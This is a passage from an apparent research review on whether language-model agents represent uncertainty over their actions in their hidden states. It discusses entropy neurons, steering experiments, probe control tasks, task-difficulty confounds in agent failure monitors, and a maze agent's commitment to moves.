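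The two entropies may often rise and fall together. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) measured token entropy in agents that searched the web or fixed software. Entropy tended to spike at the start of an action and fall as the agent wrote the rest of it. The pattern was clearer in the software tasks, since search results contain a lot of unpredictable text. It's unclear how many of these spikes reflect uncertainty about which action to take rather than how to word it.

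The objection applies fully when the first token settles the choice. The tool-call vector is one such case, because the model opens every call with a special marker. Kazei provides an even clearer example with small models, which either refuse or make something up when they can't answer a question. In Qwen3-1.7B, a linear probe on the hidden state before the first token could tell upcoming refusals from wrong answers, and it worked best at the deepest layer. Pushing the state along any of three candidate directions made most of the made-up answers open like refusals, typically with "As", but only about a third of them became refusals.

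Kazei then wrote the refusal opening into the response without changing the hidden state, and got the same one-in-three rate. So the push did little beyond changing the opening. Researchers could run the same control on EAST by pasting the first few words of the steered thoughts into unsteered runs and measuring how much the action entropy rises.

### Results that would escape the objection

The algebra applies only to the last layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) warns against using it to justify claims about earlier layers. EAST worked best in the middle layers, where even preference is not guaranteed to be encoded linearly.

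However, a middle layer may already hold a draft of the next-token prediction. Researchers can extract this draft with a tuned lens, which Fedzechkina and colleagues used in their comparison. The lens uses a learned matrix and a constant to estimate the final state from a middle-layer state, then applies the ordinary unembedding matrix. A middle-layer probe would have to predict action entropy better than this draft does to count as evidence that the layer encodes more than uncertainty about the next token.

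A second way to separate uncertainty about the action from uncertainty about the next token is to probe earlier tokens. At the end of the prompt, an agent's next token usually begins a thought, and the action may be a hundred tokens away, so any information about the action at that point goes beyond the next token. Models do carry some information about later tokens. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) studied how models choose between "a" and "an", which depends on the word that follows. In late layers, a probe could predict that word from the hidden state before the article. The right word was among the probe's top five guesses about 90% of the time at best, far more often than in matched controls.

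That forecast reaches only one token past the next, in a case where grammar requires the model to look ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested for forecasts of later tokens in a small model trained on an artificial language with 32 tokens. Its probes were nonlinear and had access to every layer and every earlier position, yet they clearly beat random sampling only for the next token. The results for later tokens were inconclusive, so researchers need to test whether a hidden state contains a forecast of distant tokens rather than assume it does.

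The probe that Zur and colleagues trained on Llama is closer to the evidence needed for the claim about agents, because the final answer was often many tokens away from the hidden state. EAST still lacks a readout to compare with next-token entropy, but the comparison would be simple to run. Researchers could predict the action entropy of new prompts from the output scores for the first token of the thought, then add the middle-layer hidden state to the predictor. Any improvement would be the part of the signal that uncertainty about the next token can't explain.

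### Neurons that regulate confidence

Models also have parts that adjust how confident a next-token prediction is without changing the prediction much. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how one group of them works. A few neurons (single units in a feed-forward block) in the last layer, which earlier researchers had named entropy neurons, add large amounts to the hidden state in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. In GPT-2 Small, only about a dozen of the 768 directions are like this.

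Such an addition barely changes the scores directly. But it makes the hidden state larger, so the rescaling step divides everything by a bigger number and the differences between scores shrink. If the log-odds between two tokens are 4, doubling the divisor cuts them to 2. If those are the only two tokens, the entropy rises from 0.09 to 0.37 nats, while the same token remains the more likely one.

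To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the model's predictions changed, both normally and with the divisor held constant. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with a constant divisor. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding the divisor constant made no significant difference. They also tested passages that repeat themselves, where models assign very high probability to the next token. In these passages, preventing one entropy neuron from rising above its average activation reduced the output entropy by up to 70%. This neuron therefore normally acts as a hedge, slightly increasing the model's loss when a prediction is right and preventing a large loss when a confident prediction is wrong.

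Later work supported the proposed mechanism but made it less clear that these neurons control only confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) switched off three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Entropy fell by more than 3%, while the average prediction loss changed by 0.1%. In versions of the model without the rescaling step, switching off the same neurons had almost no effect on the loss, as the mechanism predicts.

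Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Copying Modulation* that entropy neurons can also affect which answer a model gives. They gave models a false statement, such as that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, and had them complete the same sentence. Disabling entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small model, sometimes changed its answer from "English" to "Japanese". Such switches were rare, but more common than after disabling random neurons. Among answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5% switched to the false statement, compared with 0.3% in the controls.

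Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why assistant models are more confident than their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar properties, in both. These neurons are also a poor candidate for encoding uncertainty over actions. They work on one token at a time, much like a temperature setting, and raising the temperature did not stop the bandit agents from committing early.

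### Bends in the path of hidden states

Changes in hidden states from one token to the next can also contain information about next-token entropy. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, treated the hidden states at successive tokens as points on a path. If x_k is the state at token k in some layer, the step to the next token is v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k. They measured curvature as the angle between consecutive steps, averaged over three recent angles. They expected a straight path to make the next state easy to extrapolate and the next token easy to predict.

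In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, sharper bends were correlated with higher next-token entropy, mostly in the middle layers. The correlation was weak, at most about 0.15, which accounts for roughly 2% of the variation. It was nearly absent early in Pythia's training and strengthened as the model learned, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it.

King and colleagues then nudged individual hidden states by a fifth of the length of a step, 300 times for each token. When the nudges were along directions in which the path had recently moved, those that increased curvature tended to raise entropy. For nudges in random directions, or in the directions where hidden states vary most overall, there was no reliable relationship between curvature and entropy. This is good evidence that the recent path matters, but weaker evidence that curvature itself does, because moving a state along its path changes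 other things too. The researchers also trained small models with a penalty on curvature, and these had slightly lower entropy than ordinary models and predicted text about equally well.

Curvature isn't a direction in any one hidden state, so EAST's formula and an ordinary linear probe could both miss it. The result also concerns only tokens. King and colleagues point out that a prediction split between "happy" and "glad" can have the same entropy as one split between "happy" and "expired". For an agent, the first split may only affect wording, while the second could change its action.

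### Entropy in a model's own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs of next-token entropy much earlier in a large model and then tried to steer the model with them. Their main model was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. They first had five assistant models process their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions, and each model had lower next-token entropy on its own answers. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. The base version of Llama, which had not been trained as an assistant, had almost no gap.

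To look for an internal counterpart, they grouped hidden states into bins by the value of each of eight quantities and averaged the states in each bin. The quantities included the entropy of the prediction the model was about to make, the entropy of the prediction after that, and the surprise of the token it had just received. Surprise is −ln P(token), so a token to which the model gave a 1% chance has a surprise of 4.6 nats. At layer 21, the averages for every quantity formed a curve ordered by value.

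Layer 21 is far from the output, so the last-layer algebra doesn't guarantee these curves. In one curve, the hidden states are even sorted by the entropy of the prediction after next. But predictable stretches of text tend to stay predictable, so hidden states that encoded only the current entropy would probably also form an ordered curve when sorted by that later entropy. Averaging also hides the scatter among hidden states, so ordered averages don't show how accurately a readout could predict entropy from a single one.

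The curves pointed in different directions depending on who had written the text. When the base and assistant versions of Llama both processed web text, the cosine similarity between matching points at layer 21 was 0.33 to 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities. When the base model processed web text and the assistant processed its own responses, the similarity was negative for all eight, from −0.06 to −0.38. G. and Lindsey then kept the model and chat format fixed and replaced only the assistant's turns with another model's. The two sets of curves were still nearly orthogonal. It is less clear whether the two sets had the same shape. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement of points, the values are 0.2 to 0.5 in the main text, but at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities at layer 21 in the appendix.

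An entropy probe trained only on web text would therefore probably fail on the model's own writing. A single linear probe could still work on both, but researchers would have to train it on both kinds of text. For example, if entropy lies along the direction u₁ in one kind of text and an orthogonal direction u₂ in the other, a probe with weights u₁ + u₂ responds equally to both. This matters for agents because their prompts mix their own thoughts with tool outputs, a setting that G. and Lindsey did not test.

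### Steering entropy and steering surprise

If the entropy curve controlled the model's output entropy, moving a hidden state to the point for 0.9 nats should bring output entropy close to 0.9 nats. G. and Lindsey pushed the states in layers 4 to 20 towards each of 20 points on the curve, covering 0 to 0.93 nats. Each push was 1.5 times the distance from the overall average to the point. Across the whole range, output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text. The slopes of output entropy against the target were 0.011 and 0.035, compared with about 1 for full control.

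Steering along the surprise curve worked much better than steering along the entropy curve. Pushing towards high surprise raised the output entropy and pushing towards low surprise lowered it, by roughly as much as the targets differed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two tests used different layers and strengths. The surprise test steered layers 0 to 39 by half the distance to each point. The entropy test pushed three times as hard in proportion, but it didn't steer layers 21 to 39, where the model may do much of the relevant computation. Testing both curves in the same layers would show whether the difference is real.

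Another experiment supports a role for surprise without any steering. The researchers took a fixed text with output entropy H, appended one token with surprise S and measured the new entropy H′. The results approximately followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + β

The average surprise of a token sampled from the model is H, so S − H measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. The slope a was similar for the base model, for the assistant model on web text and for the assistant in a chat. The constant β was close to zero in the first two cases and strongly negative in the chat. Suppose a is 0.3, H is 0.50 nats and the new token has a surprise of 1.00 nats. Entropy rises to 0.65 nats if β is zero, but falls to 0.45 nats if β is −0.4, despite the surprising token.

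Surprise is about a token the model has already read, while entropy measures uncertainty about the next one. The surprise curve is therefore an example of a direction that raises entropy through a different variable, and EAST's vector could be another. Early in a game, when entropy is high, the agent has seen few scores that could help it predict the next, so the vector might partly represent that recent results were surprising. Adding it might then make the agent less decided for that reason. Researchers could test this by measuring how surprising the payoff tokens are in each round, removing the part of the vector associated with surprise, and checking whether the rest still makes the agent less decided.

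### Settling on a topic before the first word

G. and Lindsey also studied the choice of topic, which spans a whole response. They gave the models eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 responses to each. For every prompt, the most common topic made up a larger share of responses from the assistant version of Llama than from the base model. The spread over topics is closer to action entropy than token entropy is, because it ignores differences in wording.

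The choice of topic also affected token entropy. The researchers started the assistant's response with words such as "Haggis is", after either the open prompt or one that asked about haggis. The rest of the response had higher token entropy after the open prompt in all eight cases. The effect was reversed in the base model.

In a further test, the researchers asked the model whether someone else had written the start of its response. They also replaced the stored information from the user's prompt, which later tokens could draw on, with information from a prompt about a specific topic, such as haggis. If the model had freely written about another food, this swap could make it wrongly report interference. If its response began with a planted sentence about haggis, the swap made it stop reporting interference.

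They then split the effect of the swap into two parts. The part along the entropy and surprise curves did nothing, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. So the model uses information about the topic of its response that is separate from these measures of token-level uncertainty. However, the swapped-in prompt named haggis, so the information may reflect what the user requested rather than a choice the model made. The information also identifies the topic without showing how close the choice was. With a few hundred open prompts instead of eight, researchers could test whether the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicts the spread over topics better than the first token's entropy does.

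## Could a probe be reading difficulty, length or position instead?

A probe learns whatever in the hidden states helps it predict its labels. If agents are less decided on hard tasks, a probe that detects hard tasks will appear to detect uncertainty. If agents become more decided as a run goes on, prompt length and step number will also predict action entropy, which may explain part of the EAST vector. A probe that beats next-token entropy could still be relying on difficulty or length, because these may predict action entropy where next-token entropy doesn't.

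### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tackled a simpler problem: a flexible enough probe can memorise its labels, whatever the hidden states represent. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeping it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a verb, for example. No rule of grammar explains these labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

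| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate, but it learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to access in the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

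*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and other cautions that researchers still follow. One is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, because even random features carry a lot of decodable information. Another is not to assume that a model uses whatever a probe finds. The paper also notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to how control tasks are designed. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best strategy for a probe is to memorise each word's label.

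Agents' prompts rarely repeat, so a control for an entropy probe can't give each prompt a fixed random label, as it could with words. The nearest control would give each task a random entropy and use it for every prompt from that task. If the training and test prompts came from the same tasks, a probe could score well just by recognising the task. Testing on tasks left out of training prevents this.

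A highly selective probe may still be reading difficulty or length. Suppose a probe picks up only the round number in the button game, and its predictions correlate with action entropy at 0.8. If we shuffle the entropies across all prompts and retrain the probe, the correlation drops to about zero, because the round number no longer predicts the labels. The probe therefore looks highly selective even though it reads only the round number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

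### How a predictor can score 0.90 without seeing the run

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how much task difficulty alone can contribute to the scores of systems that monitor an agent and predict whether its run will fail. These systems often report an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94. The study is about failure rather than action entropy, so it doesn't test whether agents encode uncertainty over their actions, but a probe for action entropy could also score well by picking up task difficulty.

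Their example uses two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Now take a predictor that never sees a run and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. With 10 failures and 10 successes, the AUROC comes from 100 pairs. A pair earns one point if the failed run has the higher score and half a point for a tie:

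| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | 0 |

The predictor gets 90 points out of 100, for a pooled AUROC of 0.900. Within each task, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is exactly 0.500, which means it ranks tasks by difficulty without predicting which attempts at a task will fail.

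In general, if w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and the same model:

A_pooled = w A_within + (1 − w) A_cross

Here w, the share of pairs from the same task, is 0.18. It is much smaller in a large benchmark, where each run is paired with thousands of runs from other tasks and only a few from its own. In the two single-model datasets for which the researchers report this comparison, more than 99.93% of pairs came from different tasks. With w at 0.07%, raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would add less than 0.0004 to the pooled score if comparisons between tasks did not improve.

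A difficulty oracle, which scored each run by how often the same model had failed the same task in its other attempts, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on 80,036 runs by three Llama models. Monitors that observed the first few turns of a run had much lower pooled scores, and reached only about 0.50 to 0.55 among attempts at the same task. EarlyEval, a publicly released monitor, scored up to 0.72 pooled before the agent had taken any action, but exactly 0.5 within tasks, because every attempt at a task starts from the same information.

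### Hidden states and failure within a task

To check whether the monitors had missed something in the agents' hidden states, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict failure. They used recorded runs from two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each of which had attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. They cut the runs off after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns and trained the probes on the last token's hidden state from several layers, keeping all attempts at a task on the same side of the train/test split. Within-task scores require tasks with both successes and failures, which left 174 tasks for Qwen. For Laguna, the researchers also excluded very long runs to save memory, which left 142.

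The mean within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. After correction for multiple tests, one Qwen configuration remained significant, at 0.551, and no Laguna configuration did. The same hidden states predicted the code repository almost perfectly and run length with an R² of up to 0.98. A feature that directly encoded the outcome scored 1.000, which shows that the method could detect a real signal.

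For Laguna, a baseline that used only length (the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns) beat the best probe on the pooled measure by 0.03 to 0.09, depending on the turn. The baseline's within-task score was 0.502 to 0.503. A high pooled score from a probe could therefore reflect difficulty, length or both.

Despite these results, the hidden states may still contain some information about the individual run. The Laguna data could rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.554, but not a weak signal such as 0.53. The probes were also trained on runs from all the tasks together, so they could reduce their training loss mainly by separating hard tasks from easy ones.

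Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, examined the effect of that kind of training in mathematical reasoning, using 256 attempts at each problem by a 7-billion-parameter model. As in earlier published work, a probe on the first four tokens of an attempt predicted whether the final answer would be right, with a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Within problems, the same probe scored 0.496, which is about chance. Bulut then subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on what was left. It scored 0.490 at token 4 and 0.556 at token 32. Most of the signal came from three of the 22 test problems. In two of those, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning, which the probe could detect early from the hidden states.

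Information about the run can also appear later. In the Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, a predictor that observed the agent's behaviour improved from a within-task AUROC of 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Across 17 models in another dataset, failures were easier to predict for weaker agents, with within-task scores falling from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

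Measuring position as a fraction of the run can also create a false signal. Many studies place checkpoints at a point such as 25%, which can't be located until the run has ended. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor that used such checkpoints. It scored 0.630 at the 25% point, but 0.566 at a fixed turn where it had seen about as much of the run. Final length alone scored 0.614. A probe for action entropy has the same problem if its checkpoints depend on how long the agent eventually takes to decide.

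### A matching test for action entropy

A probe that predicts failure poorly may still predict action entropy well. Whether a run fails depends partly on random choices the agent hasn't made yet, so even a perfect reading of its current state may not predict the outcome. The action distribution doesn't depend on later steps, because the model, the prompt and the sampling settings fully determine it.

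This also changes what a fair comparison looks like. Ten attempts at a task can start from the same prompt and end differently, but ten copies of the same prompt all have the same action entropy. The test therefore needs prompts from the same task and the same step with different histories, such as two button games that have reached round 10 with different payoffs. The score is the share of these pairs in which the probe predicts a higher entropy for the prompt with the higher measured entropy:

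A_matched = P(ŷ_i > ŷ_j | H_i > H_j, same task, same step)

Ties again count half. Suppose a probe detects nothing but the round number and predicts lower entropy in later rounds:

| Prompt | Round | Action entropy | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.69 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 0.50 | −2 |
| C | 10 | 0.17 | −10 |
| D | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The probe correctly ranks the four pairs from different rounds and ties on the two from the same round. Its pooled score over all six pairs is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, and its matched score is 0.5.

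Rahn and colleagues' recordings already allow comparisons between prompts from the same round. They ran each version of the button game 65 times, which gives 2,080 pairs of runs in every round. The first round can't be used because all its prompts are the same, and in many pairs from later rounds, both prompts will have zero entropy. The other early rounds should still provide thousands of comparisons. Some will be unreliable with only 25 completions per prompt, so it would help to draw more completions or keep only pairs with clearly different entropies. Researchers would also need to match or adjust for prompt length, which can differ within a round because the agent's thoughts differ in length.

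The test would also work for software agents if researchers first decided which commands count as the same action. The recordings of Laguna and Qwen include the exact tokens that each model processed, so researchers could restore each of the ten attempts at a task to its state after turn 5 and sample the next action 25 times. For one model, this would produce 125,000 short completions and 22,500 pairs, or fewer if some attempts end before turn 5.

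A probe with a good matched score might still be picking up the gap between the two buttons' average payoffs rather than the agent's uncertainty about which to press, because histories that lead to different entropies also contain different evidence. The gap and the uncertainty will be correlated in most prompts, but not when an agent settles too soon. For example, one agent committed to Button 1 after four presses, when the gap was well within the noise. A probe for the strength of the evidence would predict that this agent was undecided, while a probe for action entropy would predict that it had decided.

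### When output entropy does almost as well

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, compared a hidden-state probe with much stronger baselines than most studies use. They wrote groups of four physics problems that differed only in an irrelevant detail. In one group, the problems asked for the kinetic energy of a moving object and mentioned the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly every time, but the log-probability it gave the right answer fell by 1.03 nats when the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres. In half of the 140 groups, an irrelevant change caused a drop of at least 0.5 nats, and the researchers called these groups sensitive.

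They then tried to predict this sensitivity before the model answered, testing each predictor on groups it hadn't seen:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict correct answers | 0.766 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Fitted next-token entropy | 0.727 |
| Words of the problem | 0.651 |

The sensitivity probe scored 0.11 higher than a baseline that used the words of the problem. It scored 0.033 higher than a classifier trained on next-token entropy with the same labels, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the two were statistically indistinguishable.

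The study was too small to show whether the probe's lead is real. The width of the interval suggests that reliably detecting a true difference of 0.033 would take about 20 times as many groups, or nearly 3,000. Adding hidden states to a model that combined nine other measurements, including entropy and prompt length, raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for that gain barely included zero.

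The top row again points to difficulty, because a probe trained to predict correct answers did as well as one trained on sensitivity itself. Difficulty doesn't explain everything, since the sensitivity probe still scored 0.738 after the researchers removed the part of its score that correctness could explain. The probe scored 0.750 with whole areas of physics held out, but a test with shuffled labels couldn't distinguish this from chance, so it is less clear how far the result generalises. Sensitivity to irrelevant details also differs from action entropy, because a model can be sure of its answer on all four versions while its confidence shifts slightly.

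### Probes work worse where answers vary

Uncertainty can affect a probe's accuracy even when the probe predicts something other than uncertainty. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling*, 2025) asked six models for facts such as the year a historical figure died, typically 20 times each, and measured how much the answers varied. They sorted the questions by this variation, divided them into overlapping segments and trained a separate linear probe on each segment to recover the true date or place from the hidden states. Probes did worse in segments where the answers varied more. Across the models and datasets, the rank correlations between variation and the probes' R² ranged from −0.67 to −0.99, except in two cases where the answers hardly varied.

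The correlations are this high partly because neighbouring segments share many questions, so their scores change smoothly, and because averaging over a segment hides differences between individual questions. The researchers suggest that when the model is uncertain, its answer depends on more features of the hidden state, which makes the relationship harder for a probe to learn. A simpler possibility is that models have seen less about obscure people and places, which makes their answers more variable and their hidden states less informative.

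A probe trained to predict one quantity can accidentally signal uncertainty about it. For example, a decoder trained to predict an agent's next move would probably be less confident when the agent is undecided, even if nothing in the hidden state represented action entropy. To show that action entropy is explicitly encoded, researchers should train a probe on it directly and check that the probe adds information about entropy beyond the decoder's confidence.

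### What probes have already passed

Several probes have done well against at least some of these controls. Zur and colleagues' probe predicted Llama's outcomes better from Llama's own hidden states than from Gemma's on the same text. Okcu and colleagues used a nonlinear probe to measure how decided a maze agent was, and it beat baselines based on length and position.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses another kind of control. It trained linear probes to recover the beliefs that a good observer would hold about the hidden process behind a text, and also those of an observer who assumed a different process. Both sets of beliefs can be calculated from the same text, but the probes recovered the second set well only when the two processes were similar. If the probes were mostly calculating the beliefs themselves rather than reading them from the model's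 representations, there would be less reason to expect better recovery for the right process. However, the experiment tested beliefs about the world rather than uncertainty about actions.

The best evidence with held-out tasks comes from failure prediction. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on agents playing a text-based crafting game. For two of the three models, the probes predicted failure after the first round on tasks not used in training, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81. When used to stop runs likely to fail, the probes also saved more computation than a predictor based on length, error messages and token probabilities. Adding that predictor's features to a probe gave no further benefit.

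Holding out tasks prevents a probe from memorising them, but the probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common, such as recipes with many steps. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues think difficulty may explain early results like those of Ruan and colleagues. However, Ruan and colleagues used small agents, and failures seem easier to predict in weaker agents, so some of the signal could be about the run itself. Ruan and colleagues had eight attempts at each crafting task, enough to calculate a within-task score.

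Defenders of probes can also argue that difficulty isn't always a distraction, because a model that represents how hard a problem is for it may be representing why it is undecided. This is fair if the probe's predictions follow the agent's own action entropy even when the agent finds an apparently hard task easy or an apparently easy task hard. If they follow only the task's general difficulty, the probe has found something that could probably be read just as well from another model's hidden states.

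### Controls for a convincing probe

A convincing probe of action uncertainty would need at least these controls:

- Hold out whole tasks, including at least one type of task that the probe never saw in training.
- Compare prompts from the same task and step, with similar lengths and different histories, and report that score next to the pooled one.
- Shuffle the entropies among those matched prompts and retrain the probe many times, to find out what scores chance can produce.
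- Fit baselines to the same labels using task difficulty, prompt length, step number and the model's output scores, and give a confidence interval for the probe's lead over the best of them.
- Train the same kind of probe on another model's hidden states for the same text, choosing a model at least as capable as the agent.
- Include prompts where the agent is settled despite weak evidence, and prompts where it is undecided despite strong evidence.

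## Does the model use the signal when it chooses?

A probe could pass all these controls and still read a quantity that doesn't affect the agent's choice. To find out whether the agent uses it, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. They have tried this in tasks involving mazes, quiz questions, word lists and a crafting game. Some edits had large effects, while others had none.

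### What an intervention can show

Adding a vector to a hidden state can change behaviour just by moving the state away from the value the model computed, whatever the vector's direction. The usual check is to add a random vector of the same length, much like the shuffled vector in the EAST experiments. If the chosen vector changes behaviour and the random one doesn't, the vector's length can't be the whole explanation. This check is easy to pass, though, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. A vector built from real hidden states will usually point along the high-variance directions, where later layers are probably more responsive.

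A push can also take the state outside its normal range. If a coordinate usually lies between −1 and 1 and the researcher sets it to 5, the model's reaction may be poor evidence of how it treats a value of 0.5. This is less of a concern if smaller pushes have smaller effects of the same kind.

Failed edits are harder to interpret. If an edit has no effect, that shows only that changing that direction doesn't work at that layer, position and strength. Other positions may carry the same information, or the text already written may determine the choice. Without a positive control, meaning an edit known to work in the same model with the same method, the failure may also be due to the method.

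### How a maze agent settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues used both probes and interventions to study one agent, gpt-oss-20b, which had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9×9 grid. At each step, the model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned, and named one of four moves. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, forced an immediate choice at each point, and recorded the probability of each move.

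These probabilities differ from the action distribution, because an agent split 60 to 40 between two moves when interrupted might always choose the same move if it were not interrupted.

Across 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The researchers also computed a decisiveness score, 1 − H/ln 4, where H is the entropy over the four moves. The score is 0 when all four moves are equally likely and 1 when one is certain. It rose from 0.34 to 0.91, which means entropy fell from about 0.91 to 0.12 nats.

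The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the trace, and the preferred move changed six times on average before it. Commitment can be identified only in hindsight, because even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preference had a 9% chance of changing again.

In 753 decisions, the researchers could also find a sentence where the text committed to the move. The forced choice settled before that sentence in all but one case, with a median lead of 523 tokens. But their definition places the textual commitment late, because a single later mention of another move rules a sentence out. Only 37% of decisions settled before the text first mentioned any candidate move, so the agent had usually started discussing moves in writing by then.

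The agent's uncertainty about the maze barely changed as it settled on a move. In 45 decisions, the researchers asked the agent about its surroundings throughout its reasoning, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Around the point where it committed to a move, the average entropy of its answers fell only from 0.392 to 0.336 bits, and their accuracy went from 82.8% to 83.0%. The agent's preferred move changed 682 times in these traces, but the correctness of any of its six answers changed in only 14 of those cases. An agent can evidently become much surer of its move without learning much about its surroundings.

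### The gap between belief and action

The gap in the paper's title is the value an agent gives up by not taking the best move under its own beliefs. Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate the agent's belief about the state of the maze, and inferred how much it valued each state from the moves it made. If Q(s, a) is the value of the state that move a leads to from state s, the gap is:

R = max_b E[Q(s, b)] − E[Q(s, a)]

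Each expected value is an average over the states the agent might be in. In a constructed example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, while moving up has 3.95, a gap of 1.48. An agent that learned its exact position before choosing could expect 5.34, so uncertainty about the maze accounts for a further loss of 1.39.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The probes' estimate of the agent's position also became less precise, matching the correct cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

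Some of that improvement may come from how they inferred the values. They fitted one set of values to the moves made without reasoning and another to the moves made after reasoning. The second set predicted held-out moves more accurately (45.2% against 29.2%). Moves that the fitted values predict well will also look close to optimal under those values, so the gap would tend to shrink even if the agent's use of its beliefs hadn't changed.

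### Editing the maze agent's decision

Okcu and colleagues then looked for decisiveness in the hidden states of up to 12 tokens immediately before the forced choice. A nonlinear readout predicted the decisiveness score on held-out runs with a rank correlation of 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a baseline based on length and 0.371 for one based on position. Decisiveness can therefore be decoded from these states, but a nonlinear readout can't show that it is explicitly encoded.

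The split between training and test data is also fairly weak. All the runs used the same maze, which has only 142 valid states, so each state came up about nine times on average. Whole runs were held out for testing, but they repeat states from the training runs, so the readout could have learned which places in the maze make for easy decisions.

The researchers edited the same 12-token window in several ways:

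| Edit | Forced choice became the intended move |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with a move | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction of the same length | 3.6% |
| Copying a few dimensions from a run that preferred another move | 0% |
| Copying the whole window from such a run, at the best layer | 20.8% |

Copying the whole window changed the move in 25.0% of pairs, and in 20.8% of pairs the new move was the donor's. Random disruption would have produced the donor's move in about a third of the changes, so the window does have some influence. But 25.0% and 20.8% are 6 and 5 out of 24, which suggests that the number of pairs may have been small.

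Changing the text had much larger effects. In one test, the researchers appended a sentence saying that, on a second look at the grid, the runner-up move was correct. The model switched to that move in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

So an undecided agent was easier to sway, but this doesn't show that it consulted a representation of its uncertainty. The same pattern would appear if the sentence always added 4 to the log-odds of the runner-up against the leading move. If the two moves have probabilities of 60% and 30%, the leader is ahead by 0.69 in log-odds, so the sentence makes the runner-up more likely. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the leader is ahead by 4.6 and stays ahead.

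In another test, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another. When forced to choose, the model mostly favored the move that went with the reasoning, which had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, against 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that went with the prompt. This held even when they used only the first tenth of the reasoning. That is odd, because in ordinary traces the eventual move has an average probability of only 0.35 at that stage. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the pairs may have included many decisions that settled unusually early.

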